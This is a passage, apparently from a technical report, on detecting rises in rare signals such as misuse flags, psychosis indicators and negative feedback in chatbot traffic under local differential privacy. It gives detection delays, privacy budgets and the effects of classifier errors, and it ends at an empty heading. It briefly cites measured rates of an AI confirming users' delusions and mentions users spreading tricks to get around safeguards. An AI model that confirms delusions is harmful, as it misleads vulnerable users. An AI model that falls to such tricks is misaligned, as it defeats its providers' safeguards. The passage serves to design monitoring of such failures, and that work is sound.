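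The theorem's explicit threshold is too cautious for practical use. Suppose the share of 1s rises from 10% to 40% after 100,000 reports, with ε = 1 and η = 5%. The average difference between the two sides passes the threshold only after about 6,600 more reports. Yu and colleagues recommend setting such thresholds by simulation.

#### How extra features increase the cost

Berrett and Yu mainly study a harder problem, in which each device has d features, such as conversation length or time of day, and one outcome, such as a satisfaction score. The goal is to detect any change in how the average outcome depends on the features.

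The method divides the range of the features into equal cubes. For each cube, the device sends two noisy numbers. The first indicates whether its features fall in that cube, and the second is the outcome if they do and zero otherwise. The provider uses the totals to estimate the average outcome in every cube before and after each possible split, and raises an alarm if the largest difference passes a threshold.

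Ignoring logarithms and holding the other quantities fixed, the delay is of order 1/κ^(2+d) without privacy and 1/(ε²κ^(2+2d)) with it. The extra power of κ comes from the cubes, whose sides can't be much longer than κ without averaging away a change that affects only a small region. A cube therefore contains a fraction of roughly κ^d of the reports. Without privacy, the provider needs about 1/κ² reports from inside the cube, so about 1/κ^(2+d) in total. With privacy, every device adds noise to every cube's total, including the cubes its features don't fall in. The signal per report is then about κ^(1+d), while the noise per report is about 1/ε. The number of reports needed grows as the square of the noise-to-signal ratio.

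Privacy therefore multiplies the delay by about 1/(ε²κ^d). For κ = 0.1, the 1/κ^d part is 10 with one feature, 100 with two and 1,000 with three. Similarly, privacy makes changes in sparse networks harder to locate because few of the noisy bits relate to an actual link. A lower bound in the paper shows that the rate with privacy is the best possible apart from a logarithmic factor.

The paper's simulation has one feature, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a change after 5,000 of 10,000 reports. Before the change, the average outcome is 0 everywhere. Afterward, it is +½ for low values of the feature and −½ for high values, with a steep transition in the middle. The overall average remains 0, so a monitor that tracked only the mean outcome would miss the change. To choose the thresholds, Berrett and Yu took 10,000 noisy reports from before the change and shuffled them 1,000 times. The false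 alarm probability stayed within the 10% target for every ε from 1 to 6.

### Estimates that stay valid under constant checking

Someone watching a dashboard may prefer an estimate of the current share to an alarm score. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a single check at a sample size fixed in advance. If the provider recalculates the interval after every report, the interval will eventually exclude the true share. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that all contain the true share with a chosen probability, such as 95%, so the provider can check as often as it likes and stop at any time.

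Waudby-Smith, Wu and Ramdas (2022), in *Nonparametric extensions of randomized response for private confidence sets*, construct such sequences from locally private reports. For bits, the center of the interval is the usual estimate from randomized response. After t reports, one version extends on each side of it by

√[ (tβ² + 1)/(2t²c²β²) · log(√(tβ² + 1)/η) ],

where c is tanh(ε/2), η is the allowed probability of error, and β is a setting that makes the intervals narrowest around a chosen sample size. Noise makes every interval wider by exactly the factor 1/c. At ε = 1, a 95% sequence tuned for 10,000 reports has a margin of 3.3 percentage points there, compared with 1.5 without noise. A comparable interval for a single check has a margin of 2.9 points, so the right to check continuously is fairly cheap.

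This version stays valid if the share drifts, but it then covers the average share since monitoring began, which changes slowly after a long stable period. In one simulated comparison of two treatments, the average difference so far turned positive at subject 618, but the lower confidence limit rose above zero only at subject 1,654.

*Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) shows how to turn confidence sequences into a faster alarm. The monitor starts a new sequence with every report and raises an alarm when no single value lies in all the intervals. If each sequence has error probability η, the average run length is at least 1/η.

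The method needs only valid confidence sequences, so it also works with the private ones. For the rise from 10% to 40% at ε = 1, with a run length of one year at 100,000 reports a day, the width formula gives an estimated delay of about 510 reports if the provider knows the old rate, or about 600 if it has to learn that rate from 100,000 earlier reports. CUSUM takes 416, but the provider must also know the new rate. Shekhar and Ramdas describe a variant that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. With a limit of 5%, it takes about 810 reports, compared with 6,600 for Berrett and Yu's explicit threshold, so most of the 6,600 comes from loose constants, not privacy. The drawback is computation, since the number of open sequences grows with every report. All these figures assume a β tuned for a change of about this size.

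For measurements such as response times, a provider may care more about a quantile than the mean. *Asymptotic Anytime-Valid Quantile Inference under Local Differential Privacy* (Cai, Hu and Wu, 2026) gives confidence sequences for quantiles. Each device gives a randomized yes-or-no answer to whether its value is below the current estimate, and the answer moves the estimate up or down. The guarantee is approximate at first and becomes accurate as reports accumulate, whereas the guarantee from Waudby-Smith and colleagues holds at every sample size.

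The privacy noise increases the variance of the estimate by a much larger factor for extreme quantiles. At ε = 1, it multiplies the variance by 4.7 for the median, 11 for the 90th percentile and 94 for the 99th. As with rare signals, this happens because the true answers vary less toward the extremes while the noise stays the same.

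## Working out how many reports a rare signal needs

Most signals an AI provider would want to watch for are far rarer than the 10% signal in the examples so far, so a builder first needs a realistic base rate.

### Published base rates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates for both users and messages. In a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's active users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) counts conversations instead. A language model rated 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 and found that 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, for example because the AI confirmed a delusion.

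Negative feedback can be much more common. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. About 7% of the developers' messages had a negative tone, but they clicked thumbs up or down on only 0.6% of turns.

The figures on misuse are less direct. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design that also surveys how AI companies screen traffic, reports that Anthropic's misuse filter refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month, which measures the filter's errors rather than how common misuse is. Anthropic reports banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), up from 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). These counts can't be turned into rates without the number of active accounts, and the tenfold increase could reflect a larger user base or better detection as easily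 as more misuse.

| Signal | Per message, turn or query | Per conversation | Per user per week | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.01% | | 0.07% | OpenAI |
| Suicidal thoughts or planning | 0.05% | | 0.15% | OpenAI |
| Emotional reliance on the AI | 0.03% | | 0.15% | OpenAI |
| Severe reality distortion potential | | 0.076% | | Sharma and colleagues |
| Severe user vulnerability | | about 0.3% | | Sharma and colleagues |
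| Harmless query refused | 0.05% | | | *Exstill* |
| Extremely negative tone | 0.2% | | | Nam and colleagues |
| Thumbs up or down | 0.6% | 2% | | Nam and colleagues |
| Negative tone | 7% | | | Nam and colleagues |

These rates depend heavily on definitions. In the row on suicide, the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change the numbers for events this rare. Anthropic's classifier for suicide and self-harm on Claude.ai also flags fiction about those subjects, so the number of flags could rise without any increase in distress.

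Thumbs ratings also depend on which users choose to rate. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) assumes that users rate about 7% of good answers and are 2.5 times as likely to rate a bad one. More thumbs-down ratings can therefore mean that answers got worse, or only that a larger share of dissatisfied users started rating.

### The privacy cost factor for a small shift

Suppose a provider receives a million reports a day, and 0.1% of the true bits are 1s. Without the noise added for privacy, it counts about 1,000 of them a day, with a standard deviation of 32. If the rate doubles, the count rises by 1,000, or more than 30 standard deviations, which is easy to see on a chart.

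With randomized response at ε = 1, the provider receives about 269,400 1s a day, nearly all of them false, and the standard deviation is 444. The doubling adds only 462 to the count, or about one standard deviation. (Under central privacy, the noise in the daily total would typically be only a flag or two.)

The number of reports needed grows as the square of the ratio between random variation and signal. For a small shift in a true share p, the variance of one true bit is p(1 − p). Randomized response multiplies the shift by c = tanh(ε/2) and changes the variance to

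c²·p(1 − p) + (1 − c²)/4.

Dividing this by c²·p(1 − p) gives the privacy cost factor:

1 + e^ε/((e^ε − 1)²·p(1 − p)).

The 1 stands for the reports that the monitor would need anyway, and the rest is the cost of the noise. A rare signal is easy to monitor without noise because its natural variance is so small, but the noise does not shrink with p and swamps that variance. The formula gives these factors:

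| ε | p = 50% | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 | 45 | 397 | 3,920 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 11 | 94 | 923 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 19 | 182 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 20 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.5 |

At ε = 1 and the published rates, the factor is about 15 for a negative tone, 310 for severe vulnerability, 1,200 for severe reality distortion potential and 9,200 for messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

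A broader definition raises the base rate. In the same study of Claude.ai, milder forms of these distortions appeared in one conversation in 50 to 70, according to the news site The Decoder. That rate would lower the factor to between 48 and 66. But monitoring the milder forms helps only if they increase too. If severe cases double and mild ones stay the same, the broader definition adds variance but no signal.

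#### What a larger ε gives away

At a base rate of 0.1%, the factor falls to 2 only when ε reaches about 6.9. At that ε, receiving a 1 raises an observer's belief that the true bit is 1 from 0.1% to 50%. The belief rises to about 5% at ε = 4 and to 0.27% at ε = 1.

The need for extra reports is hard to avoid with randomized response. For rare signals and large ε, the provider needs more reports than it would if users sent their true bits, by a factor roughly equal to the number of 1s it receives for each true 1. The false 1s protect users whose true bit is 1, but they also make a shift harder for the provider to detect.

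#### How this fits the 1/ε² law

The 1/ε² law holds for a fixed base rate p. For small ε, local differential privacy multiplies the number of reports needed by about 1/(ε²·p(1 − p)), so the constant in front of 1/ε² depends on p. The factors of 4.7 and 923 at ε = 1 are both consistent with the law because they come from different base rates.

Yadav and colleagues prove limits on the factor by which privacy multiplies the number of reports needed, and these limits also depend on the base rate. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% at ε = 1, the factor could be between 117 and 1,615, so a builder who remembers only "about five times as many reports at ε = 1" could be wrong by a factor of more than a hundred.

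When ε is large, the 1/ε² law overestimates how many reports are needed. Under the law, going from ε = 1 to ε = 4 would divide the number by 16, from 923 to 58 times as many as without noise, but the true multiple at ε = 4 is 20. In this range, each additional unit of ε divides the number of extra reports the noise requires by about e, or 2.7.

### A flag rate that doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%

The table below applies the formulas for the GLRT and CUSUM to a flag rate that doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. The provider receives a million reports a day and accepts one false alarm a year. The figures are calculated, not measured on a running monitor, and assume independent reports and known rates.

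| ε | Tolerance guaranteed at 5% error | Reports until the alarm | Time until the alarm | Cost factor for the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 43,000 | 51,000 | 73 minutes | 1 |
| 6 | 117,000 | 150,000 | 3.6 hours | 2.9 |
| 4 | 603,000 | 802,000 | 19 hours | 16 |
| 2 | 5.4 million | 7.2 million | 7.2 days | 141 |
| 1 | 27 million | 36 million | 36 days | 713 |

At ε = 1, privacy multiplies the number of reports needed by 713 for the alarm and 636 for the date. Both factors are lower than the 923 in the earlier table because the formula assumes a very small shift from 0.1%, while a doubling also makes the true bits more variable. At the midpoint of 0.15%, the formula gives 616.

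A tolerance of 27 million reports dates the change only to within 27 days, which is little help in deciding which software release caused it. But this guarantee is conservative, and by the random-walk approximation the GLRT needs a tolerance of about 10 million reports, or ten days.

#### A lower threshold for a slow score

Much of the 36-day delay comes from using the simple threshold log γ, which is 19.7 here and is set high enough to cover scores that move in large steps. At ε = 1, each report moves the CUSUM score by less than 0.002. The score takes millions of reports to change noticeably, so there are few separate chances for a false alarm in a year.

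For a score that moves in such small steps, the average run length is close to e^b divided by the KL divergence, where b is the threshold. Under a slightly more exact version of this approximation, a threshold of about 5.3 is enough to limit false alarms to one a year, which cuts the delay from 36 days to about 8. Similar calculations give delays of about 8 hours at ε = 4 and 40 minutes without noise.

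The cost factor at ε = 1 drops from 713 to about 290, because the lower threshold helps the noisy monitor more. A builder should confirm these thresholds by simulation, but the simple rule is clearly too slow for a rare signal. The remaining delays in this section use the simple threshold unless a lower one is mentioned.

#### A common signal with a small shift

Privacy noise delays detection less when a signal is common, but a fault may barely change that signal's rate. Anthropic's 2025 misrouting bug at first affected only about 0.8% of requests to one model. Suppose a monitor records whether each message has a negative tone, with a base rate of 7%, as in the Google data. If every affected request led to a negative message, the rate would rise to about 7.7%. With a million reports a day, an alarm would take 69 minutes without noise and 17 hours at ε = 1. If only one in ten affected requests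 led to a negative message, it would take nearly 5 days without noise and 70 days at ε = 1.

### How volume changes the answer

More traffic shortens the delay almost in proportion, since the threshold rises only a little. For the doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%:

| Reports per day | No noise | ε = 4 | ε = 1 | ε = 1, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 11 hours | 7.1 days | 321 days | 41 days |
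| 1 million | 73 minutes | 19 hours | 36 days | 8 days |
| 10 million | 8 minutes | 2.1 hours | 4.1 days | 29 hours |
| 100 million | 54 seconds | 14 minutes | 11 hours | 4 hours |

Sharma and colleagues use 100 million conversations a day as a conservative figure for a large chatbot. At that volume, even ε = 1 allows an alarm on the day of the change. A provider with 100,000 conversations a day would need a larger ε or a different design.

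The size of the rise matters even more than volume. Under heavy noise, the number of reports needed grows as the inverse square of the rise in percentage points. At ε = 1, detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.11% takes about 100 times as many reports as detecting a doubling, and the largest provider in the table would wait about 45 days for the alarm.

#### When only one region or product changes

A change confined to one region is diluted in the pooled reports. If the region sends a fraction g of the traffic, the overall rise is only g times the regional rise, so at small ε the monitor needs about 1/g² times as much traffic. Monitoring the region separately avoids this dilution but uses only a fraction g of the reports, so detection takes 1/g times as long. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) cites estimates of about 850 million weekly ChatGPT users in December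 2025, about 18% of them in the US. Assuming equal use per person, a rise confined to the US would take about 31 times as long to detect from pooled reports as a worldwide rise of the same size. Using US reports alone would reduce that to 5.6 times as long.

Monitoring more streams creates more chances for false alarms. Suppose the provider with a million reports a day monitors ten regions of equal size separately and still accepts one false alarm a year in total. Each regional monitor can then raise one false alarm every ten years. One region produces as many reports in ten years as all ten produce in one year, so the simple threshold stays at 19.7.

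If the flag rate doubles in one region, a monitor for that region alone takes 12 hours to detect the change without noise and 8 days at ε = 4. A monitor that pools all regions takes 4 days without noise and 79 days at ε = 4. At ε = 1, the formula gives a year for the regional monitor and ten years for the pooled one. An alarm that went off at random once a year would do about as well as the regional monitor and much better than the pooled one, so the simple threshold is useless at ε = 1. With a lower threshold, the regional monitor takes about 80 days.

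A provider can split reports by product with no extra privacy loss if its servers already know which product each report comes from. Splitting them by conversation topic would require adding noise to the topic labels too, because those labels are private.

Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe distortion potential in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle. In software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic, the rate was less than 1%. If a larger share of conversations were about relationships, the overall rate would rise even if the AI behaved as before.

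They ran into this problem when they examined ratings that Claude users submitted over about a year. The rate of distortion potential rose, and so did the share of high-risk topics. The rate also rose within those topics, so the changing mix of topics could not explain the whole increase. The increase seemed to build up over several months rather than in the single sudden step that the tests assume.

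### What classifier errors do to the cost

Suppose the program on the device catches every true case but also flags 1% of harmless conversations. When the true rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the flag rate rises only from 1.10% to 1.20%. With a million reports a day, the delays become:

| | Perfect classifier | 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 73 minutes | 11 hours |
| ε = 4 | 19 hours | 29 hours |
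| ε = 1 | 36 days | 37 days |
| Cost factor at ε = 1 | 713 | 83 |

The cost factor falls from 713 to 83 only because the monitor without noise became almost nine times as slow. The private monitor also became slower, by a day. A provider that compares designs by their cost factors could therefore choose a worse classifier and think it had reduced the delay caused by privacy. The delay itself is a better basis for comparison.

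Deployed filters can have false-positive rates below 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tests filters set to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. If all those refusals were errors, the alarm without noise would take a little over two hours, compared with 73 minutes for a perfect classifier.

Error rates also vary with the subject. The filter in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) wrongly flagged 1.5% of the questions in one chemistry test and 26% of those in a harder one. If questions like the harder ones rose by 0.4 percentage points as a share of all traffic, false flags would increase by about as much as true flags do in the example. A monitor that saw only the total number of flags could not tell which kind had increased, however much data it collected.

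False positives also inflate the base rate a builder starts from. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used a word list and a moderation tool to look for abuse of chatbots on a site where people try out different models. It flagged 3.00% of user messages, but estimated that 0.90% were abusive after correcting for false positives. In the word list's hate category, only 1.3% of the flags were correct.

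#### Why a private monitor should use a looser classifier

OpenAI describes a tradeoff between precision, the share of flags that are right, and recall, the share of true cases that the system catches. Privacy noise changes the best balance between them. At ε = 1, the provider already receives so many false 1s that a few more from the classifier hardly matter. Missed cases matter much more, because they shrink the rise while the noise stays the same. If the classifier misses half of the true cases, the private monitor needs four times as many reports, while a monitor without noise needs about twice as many.

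Suppose a classifier has a strict setting that catches half of the true cases and flags 0.05% of harmless conversations, and a loose setting that catches 90% and flags 1%. Without noise, the strict setting is better, with a delay of 4.4 hours compared with 13 hours. At ε = 1, the loose setting is better, with a delay of 46 days compared with 146 days. Nobody reviews individual reports here, because almost every 1 received is false, so higher precision doesn't save reviewers' time as it usually would.

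### One bit per user per week

So far, each device has sent a noisy bit for every conversation. It could instead store its flags and send one noisy bit a week, recording whether any conversation was flagged. Suppose the million conversations a day come from 700,000 users, each of whom has ten conversations a week. If flags occur independently, the share of users with at least one flag in a week is about 1% before the doubling and 2% after.

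The rise in percentage points is ten times as large as before, so at ε = 1 the monitor needs about a hundredth as many reports, 334,000 instead of 36 million. The provider also receives only a tenth as many reports per day, 100,000 if the devices report on different days, so collecting 334,000 takes 3.3 days.

The actual delay is longer, because a bit sent two days after the change mostly covers days before the change. Allowing for this, the alarm comes after about 9 days, compared with 36 for separate reports. With lower thresholds, the delays are closer, at about 6.5 and 8 days respectively. Grouping over a month would raise the base rate further, but the bits would take longer to reflect a change.

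The weekly bit's bigger advantage is that it protects everything the user did that week at ε = 1, whereas ten separate reports at ε = 1 each guarantee only ε = 10 for the week. To give the same weekly protection, the device would have to send each report at ε = 0.1, and the monitor would then need about 3.9 billion reports.

With m conversations per user and a small weekly ε, the grouped design needs data from about 1/m³ as many users as the design with separate reports. Splitting the weekly ε across m reports makes the signal in each one m times weaker, so together they provide 1/m as much information as one report at the full weekly ε. Grouping also makes the rise m times larger, which multiplies the information by m².

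#### When misuse is concentrated in a few users

The calculation assumes that flags are spread evenly. In practice, someone who misuses an AI model once may well do it again that week. If every user with any flags has k of them, the share of users with a flag is only m/k times the share of conversations with one. Grouping then cuts the number of reports by a factor of about (m/k)² at the same ε per report. Since m times fewer reports arrive, the time needed to collect them falls by a factor of m/k². With ten conversations per user:

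| Flags per flagged user | Reduction in reports needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times fewer | 10 times shorter |
| 3 | 11 times fewer | about the same |
| 5 | 4 times fewer | 2.5 times longer |
| 10 | none | 10 times longer |

Even in the last row, the weekly bit gives much stronger privacy. If both designs must guarantee the same small ε for the whole week, grouping still needs only about a tenth as many users.

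OpenAI's figures suggest that some signals are concentrated in this way. The weekly rate among users is 7 times the rate among messages for psychosis or mania, and 5 times for emotional reliance. For suicidal thoughts and planning, the user and message definitions differ too much to compare. If both rates doubled, a monitor at ε = 1 would need about 1/49 as many weekly reports as message reports for psychosis or mania, and 1/25 as many for emotional reliance. Assuming the average user sends 25 messages a week, collecting the weekly reports would take about half as long as collecting the message reports for psychosis or mania, and the same time for emotional reliance.

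Grouping conversations also helps less when people use the model lightly. The developers Nam and colleagues studied averaged 17 conversations over nine weeks, or about two a week. Even if flags are evenly spread, grouping two conversations cuts the number of reports needed to a quarter but only halves the time to collect them.

The benefit also depends on who causes the rise. If a new trick for getting around the safeguards spreads to people who had never misused the model, the share of users with a flag rises and the weekly bit detects it. If people who already misuse the model do so twice as often, the number of flagged conversations can double while the share of users with at least one flag barely changes. A weekly bit that records whether a user had three or more flags could detect this, but its base rate would be lower, and it would miss users who tried the trick only once.

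## Checking for repeated, dependent, missing and false reports

The calculations so far assume that reports are independent and that each user's data are randomized only once. When users report repeatedly, the alarm gets more data but the privacy guarantee weakens. Dependence between users doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, but it can make the alarm less reliable. Berrett and Yu stress that their noise protects users whatever the distribution of the data, but their limit on false alarms requires independent observations.

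### Repeated reports from one user

If a device sends one report a day at ε = 1, the daily values add up to ε = 30 after 30 days. *Frequency Estimation of Evolving Data Under Local Differential Privacy* (2022) states this addition rule formally. The cap on the likelihood ratio is then e³⁰, or about ten trillion. That is the worst case, but ordinary cases can also come close to full disclosure. If a user's true bit is the same every day, a majority vote over the 30 noisy reports recovers it 99.6% of the time, compared with 73% for a single report.

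The alarm's performance doesn't reveal the privacy loss that builds up when a user reports repeatedly, because extra reports only make the alarm faster. The provider has to add up ε for each user over the whole period for which it keeps data.

The simplest remedy is to send fewer reports. Under a monthly budget of ε = 1, a device could send 30 reports at ε = 1/30 each, but for a rare signal each would carry only about 1/980 as much information as a report at ε = 1. Sending a single report at ε = 1 on a randomly chosen day is much better. Compared with 30 reports at ε = 1 each, it reduces the monitor's information by a factor of 30 instead of 980. The weekly bit described earlier also uses fewer, more informative reports.

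#### Reusing stored noise

Google's RAPPOR system, which collected statistics from Chrome users, applies randomized response twice (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014). The device first draws a noisy version of its true value, stores it, and reuses it whenever that value comes up again. It then adds fresh noise to the stored answer for each report. Someone who collects enough reports can work out the stored answer, but not the true value. The fresh noise prevents a long stored answer from serving as an identifier that links a user's reports.

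In the paper's example settings, a stored bit matches the true value 75% of the time, as with Warner's spinner (ε ≈ 1.1). The device sends a 1 with probability 75% if the stored bit is 1 and 50% if it is 0. For a one-bit signal, a single report has an ε of about 0.34, and the total ε over repeated reports never exceeds 1.1 if the true value stays the same.

Averaging over days does not remove stored noise, because each day's report contains the same error. If the million daily reports in the earlier example (ε = 1, flag rate 0.1%) come from the same million devices each day, one per device, averaging over 30 days with fresh noise reduces the standard deviation of the daily count from 444 to 81. With stored noise and no second round, devices that store a wrong answer for "not flagged" repeat it every unflagged day, so the total stays too high or too low by about 444.

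This offset is nearly as large as the rise of 462 that doubling the flag rate would cause. A CUSUM that computes its baseline from theory would therefore have the wrong baseline from the first day. In about 30% of such deployments, the offset is positive and large enough to make the score climb steadily even when the flag rate has not changed. Estimating the baseline from the same devices' earlier reports cancels the offset, but it gradually returns as devices leave and new ones store new answers.

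A change is much easier to detect once the stored noise cancels. The following calculation shows this for the doubling, assuming that the same devices report every day and that flags fall on them independently.

| Design | Rise in daily 1s | Day-to-day standard deviation | Rise in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1,000 | 32 | 32 |
| Fresh noise, ε = 1 | 462 | 444 | 1.0 |
| Stored noise only, ε = 1 | 462 | 25 | 19 |
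| Stored noise, then 10% fresh flips | 370 | 301 | 1.2 |
| RAPPOR's example settings | 125 | 484 | 0.26 |

The gain in the third row comes from a privacy leak. A user who is almost never flagged sends the same stored answer nearly every day. On a flagged day, the device sends its other stored answer, which differs from the usual one 61% of the time. When the answers differ, anyone who can link the user's reports can see the change and infer that the user was flagged. The provider could delete identifiers and keep only daily totals, but users would have to trust it to do so, and local privacy is supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

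Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin (2017), in *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately*, acknowledge this leak in the method Microsoft deployed in Windows 10. Storing answers violates differential privacy, they explain, because the collector can distinguish a user whose value changes from one whose value stays constant. Their partial fix is to flip the stored answer with a small probability each time it is sent, as in the fourth row of the table. With 10% flips, one odd day is weaker evidence, but most of the statistical advantage is also lost, and the alarm needs only about 30% fewer reports than with fresh noise.

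Their method also handles counts that change slightly from day to day, such as minutes of app use, which would otherwise trigger a new stored answer each time. Each device picks a random offset once and uses it to round the count to one of a few grid points. For example, if counts range from 0 to 10 and are rounded to either 0 or 10, a user who goes from 2 to 3 changes answer only if their offset is one particular value out of ten. Because the offsets differ between users, the rounding errors average out, and a rise across the whole population still shows up in the total.

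The remaining guarantee holds among users whose rounded values change on the same days, such as everyone who uses an app one way on weekdays and another way at weekends. Ding and colleagues measured these groups using 31 days of data on 3 million users of two apps. More than 2 million users had a single unchanging pattern, but between 1% and 5% shared their pattern with at most one other user. In misuse monitoring, users with irregular patterns may well be those who most need protection.

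#### Spending privacy only when the data change

Joseph, Ullman and colleagues (2018) criticize both systems on these grounds in *Local Differential Privacy for Evolving Data*. They argue that RAPPOR's stored answers block one simple attack but don't stop the formal privacy loss from growing, and that Microsoft's guarantee may not protect users with unusual habits. Their own method keeps ε fixed for every user over the whole period.

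The method divides time into epochs, such as weeks. At the end of each epoch, a device compares its user's recent average with the average at the last update and sends a noisy vote on whether the published estimate is out of date. If there are enough yes votes, all devices send fresh noisy estimates. Otherwise the old estimate stands. A device that detects no change votes at random, regardless of its data, so quiet periods use almost none of the privacy budget. If a device has only weak evidence of a change, it votes on that evidence in fewer epochs, so a small lasting difference does not use up its budget. Each device also has a cap on the votes and estimates it can base on its data, after which it sends only noise.

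The votes also detect changes, with a delay of up to one epoch, but each user must be able to notice the change in their own data. An accuracy of *a* requires about 1/*a*² observations per user per epoch, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a rate of 0.1%, even an accuracy of 0.1 percentage points would take a million conversations per user per epoch. The theorem also requires the affected users to form a large group. With a million users, ten groups, weekly epochs for a year, ε = 1 and a 5% failure probability, the smallest group must have about 27,000 members. The method suits common habits that change rarely, but it can't replace randomized response for a rare signal. With daily epochs, the normal shifts into and out of the weekend would count as two changes a week and use up the budget.

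#### What Apple's budget allowed

Apple announced local differential privacy in 2016 without publishing its values of ε. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (Tang, Korolova and colleagues, 2017) recovered them by decompiling the software and watching it run. Each item had an ε of 1 or 2, in line with academic practice, but the settings for the first four uses, such as emoji and new words, allowed a total ε of 16 a day. The budget was renewed daily and unused amounts rolled over, so there was no lifetime limit. One of the four features did not yet work on Macs, so the actual maximum there was 6 a day. In a test version of iOS 11, the daily allowance was at least 29 higher than before.

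These totals assume that someone can link a user's reports. Apple attached no user identifiers, and Joseph and colleagues accept that this may protect users strongly in practice, though not provably. However, *Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy* (2023) simulated repeated observations of one user under Apple's mechanism and found that they could reveal the user's preference for certain news websites or an emoji skin tone.

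Apple has since become more open about its settings. Its *Differential Privacy Overview* for iOS 11 gives an ε of 2 or 4 per contribution and a limit of one or two contributions a day for each feature. If the limits apply separately, the listed features add up to an ε of 38 a day, more than the 16 that drew the criticism. For its newer AI features, Apple polls a random sample of opted-in devices to find out whether a given prompt fragment has appeared on them. It sets the noise so that a term becomes visible only when hundreds of people use it, but the description includes neither an ε nor a lifetime limit.

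Outside pressure for disclosure has also grown. In the NIST draft *A Community‐Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, Howarth, Altman and colleagues (2025) proposed a public register of differential privacy deployments, and OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* presents a working one that records the unit of privacy along with ε. Even so, *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that companies still disclose too little. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) revisits the Apple case and argues that what a privacy budget covers, and for how long, matters more than the value of ε. A provider that publishes "ε = 1" for its monitor should therefore also publish how often a device reports and whether several questions about the same conversation share one budget.

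### Shifts that are not misuse

Randomized response shrinks every change in the flag rate by the same factor, whatever caused it. The effect of a weekly cycle or a product launch therefore stays the same size relative to a real rise in misuse, but the added noise makes that effect harder to measure and correct for.

#### Weekly cycles

Suppose a flag rate is 10% on weekdays and 13% at weekends, and a provider with 100,000 reports a day sets its alarm to catch a rise from 10% to 13% at ε = 1. With the simple threshold for one false alarm a year, the alarm would go off about nine and a half hours into every Saturday. A regular cycle like this shows up as repeated alarms on the same day of the week or at the same hour.

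The provider can correct for this by giving each day of the week its own baseline. It already knows when each report arrived, so this uses no extra privacy budget. It estimates the share of 1s received on each day of the week from past noisy reports, then scores each new report against the shares for its day. CUSUM still works because its likelihood ratios can use a different pair of distributions for every report.

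For rare signals, the noise limits how finely the provider can divide the week. With a million reports a day at ε = 1, eight weeks of history give each weekday's flag rate a standard error of 0.034 percentage points, small enough to help detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%. A separate baseline for each hour of the week would have a standard error of 0.17 points, more than the rise. Comparing whole weeks is simpler and adds little delay here, since the alarm takes about eight days anyway. At larger ε, the alarm takes hours, so the provider needs the finer baseline and has enough precision to estimate it.

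Cycles also affect how the provider should set thresholds by simulation. Berrett and Yu shuffle individual reports, which is valid when the reports are independent. With real traffic, this spreads the weekend reports evenly over the week and makes the threshold too low. Shuffling whole weeks preserves the cycle.

#### Launches and classifier updates

A new product feature can bring in different conversations, and an update to the program that flags them can change the rate overnight. Both produce an abrupt step in the rate, which is what change-point tests are designed to detect. The first check is to compare the estimated date of the change with the release dates, but at ε = 1 the estimate for a rare signal can be ten days off, and several releases may fall within that time.

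A more direct check is to collect a control signal, a second bit that should respond to the suspected cause but not to misuse. For example, it could report the presence of a harmless topic that the new feature makes more common. If both signals jump, the launch is the likelier explanation. The two questions share a privacy budget, so under heavy noise, assigning half the devices to each question works better than having every device answer both at half the ε. If the provider splits the devices, estimating the difference between the two signals takes about four times as many reports as estimating the main signal alone. If it splits ε, the difference takes more than eight times as many.

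The provider can also stagger the release of a new classifier. If a randomly chosen half of the devices keep the old version for a while, a change in user behavior should affect both halves, while a change in the classifier should affect only the half that updated. But with a million reports a day at ε = 1, it takes about 59 days to measure a difference of 0.1 percentage points between the halves with a standard error of 0.025 points. Running both versions on a public collection of chatbot logs before the release is much faster and uses no private data. The provider can then expect the estimates to jump by roughly the measured difference on the release date and reset the baseline that day.

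#### Heavy users

When one user sends many flagged conversations in a day, the true count of flags varies more than it would if the flags were independent. Suppose the usual 1,000 flags a day come from about 25 people with 40 flagged conversations each. The standard deviation of the true count is then about 200 instead of 32. At ε = 1, this raises the standard deviation of the received count only from 444 to 453, because the privacy noise is much larger. At ε = 4, it rises from 136 to 234, so a threshold calculated for independent flags will produce far too many false alarms. Repeated flags from the same users therefore become a bigger problem when a builder raises ε to speed up detection.

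Each of those users would also have a daily ε of at least 40 if every report had an ε of 1. Limiting each user to one report a day, about a randomly chosen conversation, solves both problems. It also changes what the monitor measures, from the share of conversations to an average over users. If 500,000 people use the product that day, the 25 heavy users add 0.005% to the measured rate instead of 0.1%. The provider has to decide whether it cares more about the amount of misuse or the number of people involved.

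### Missing reports

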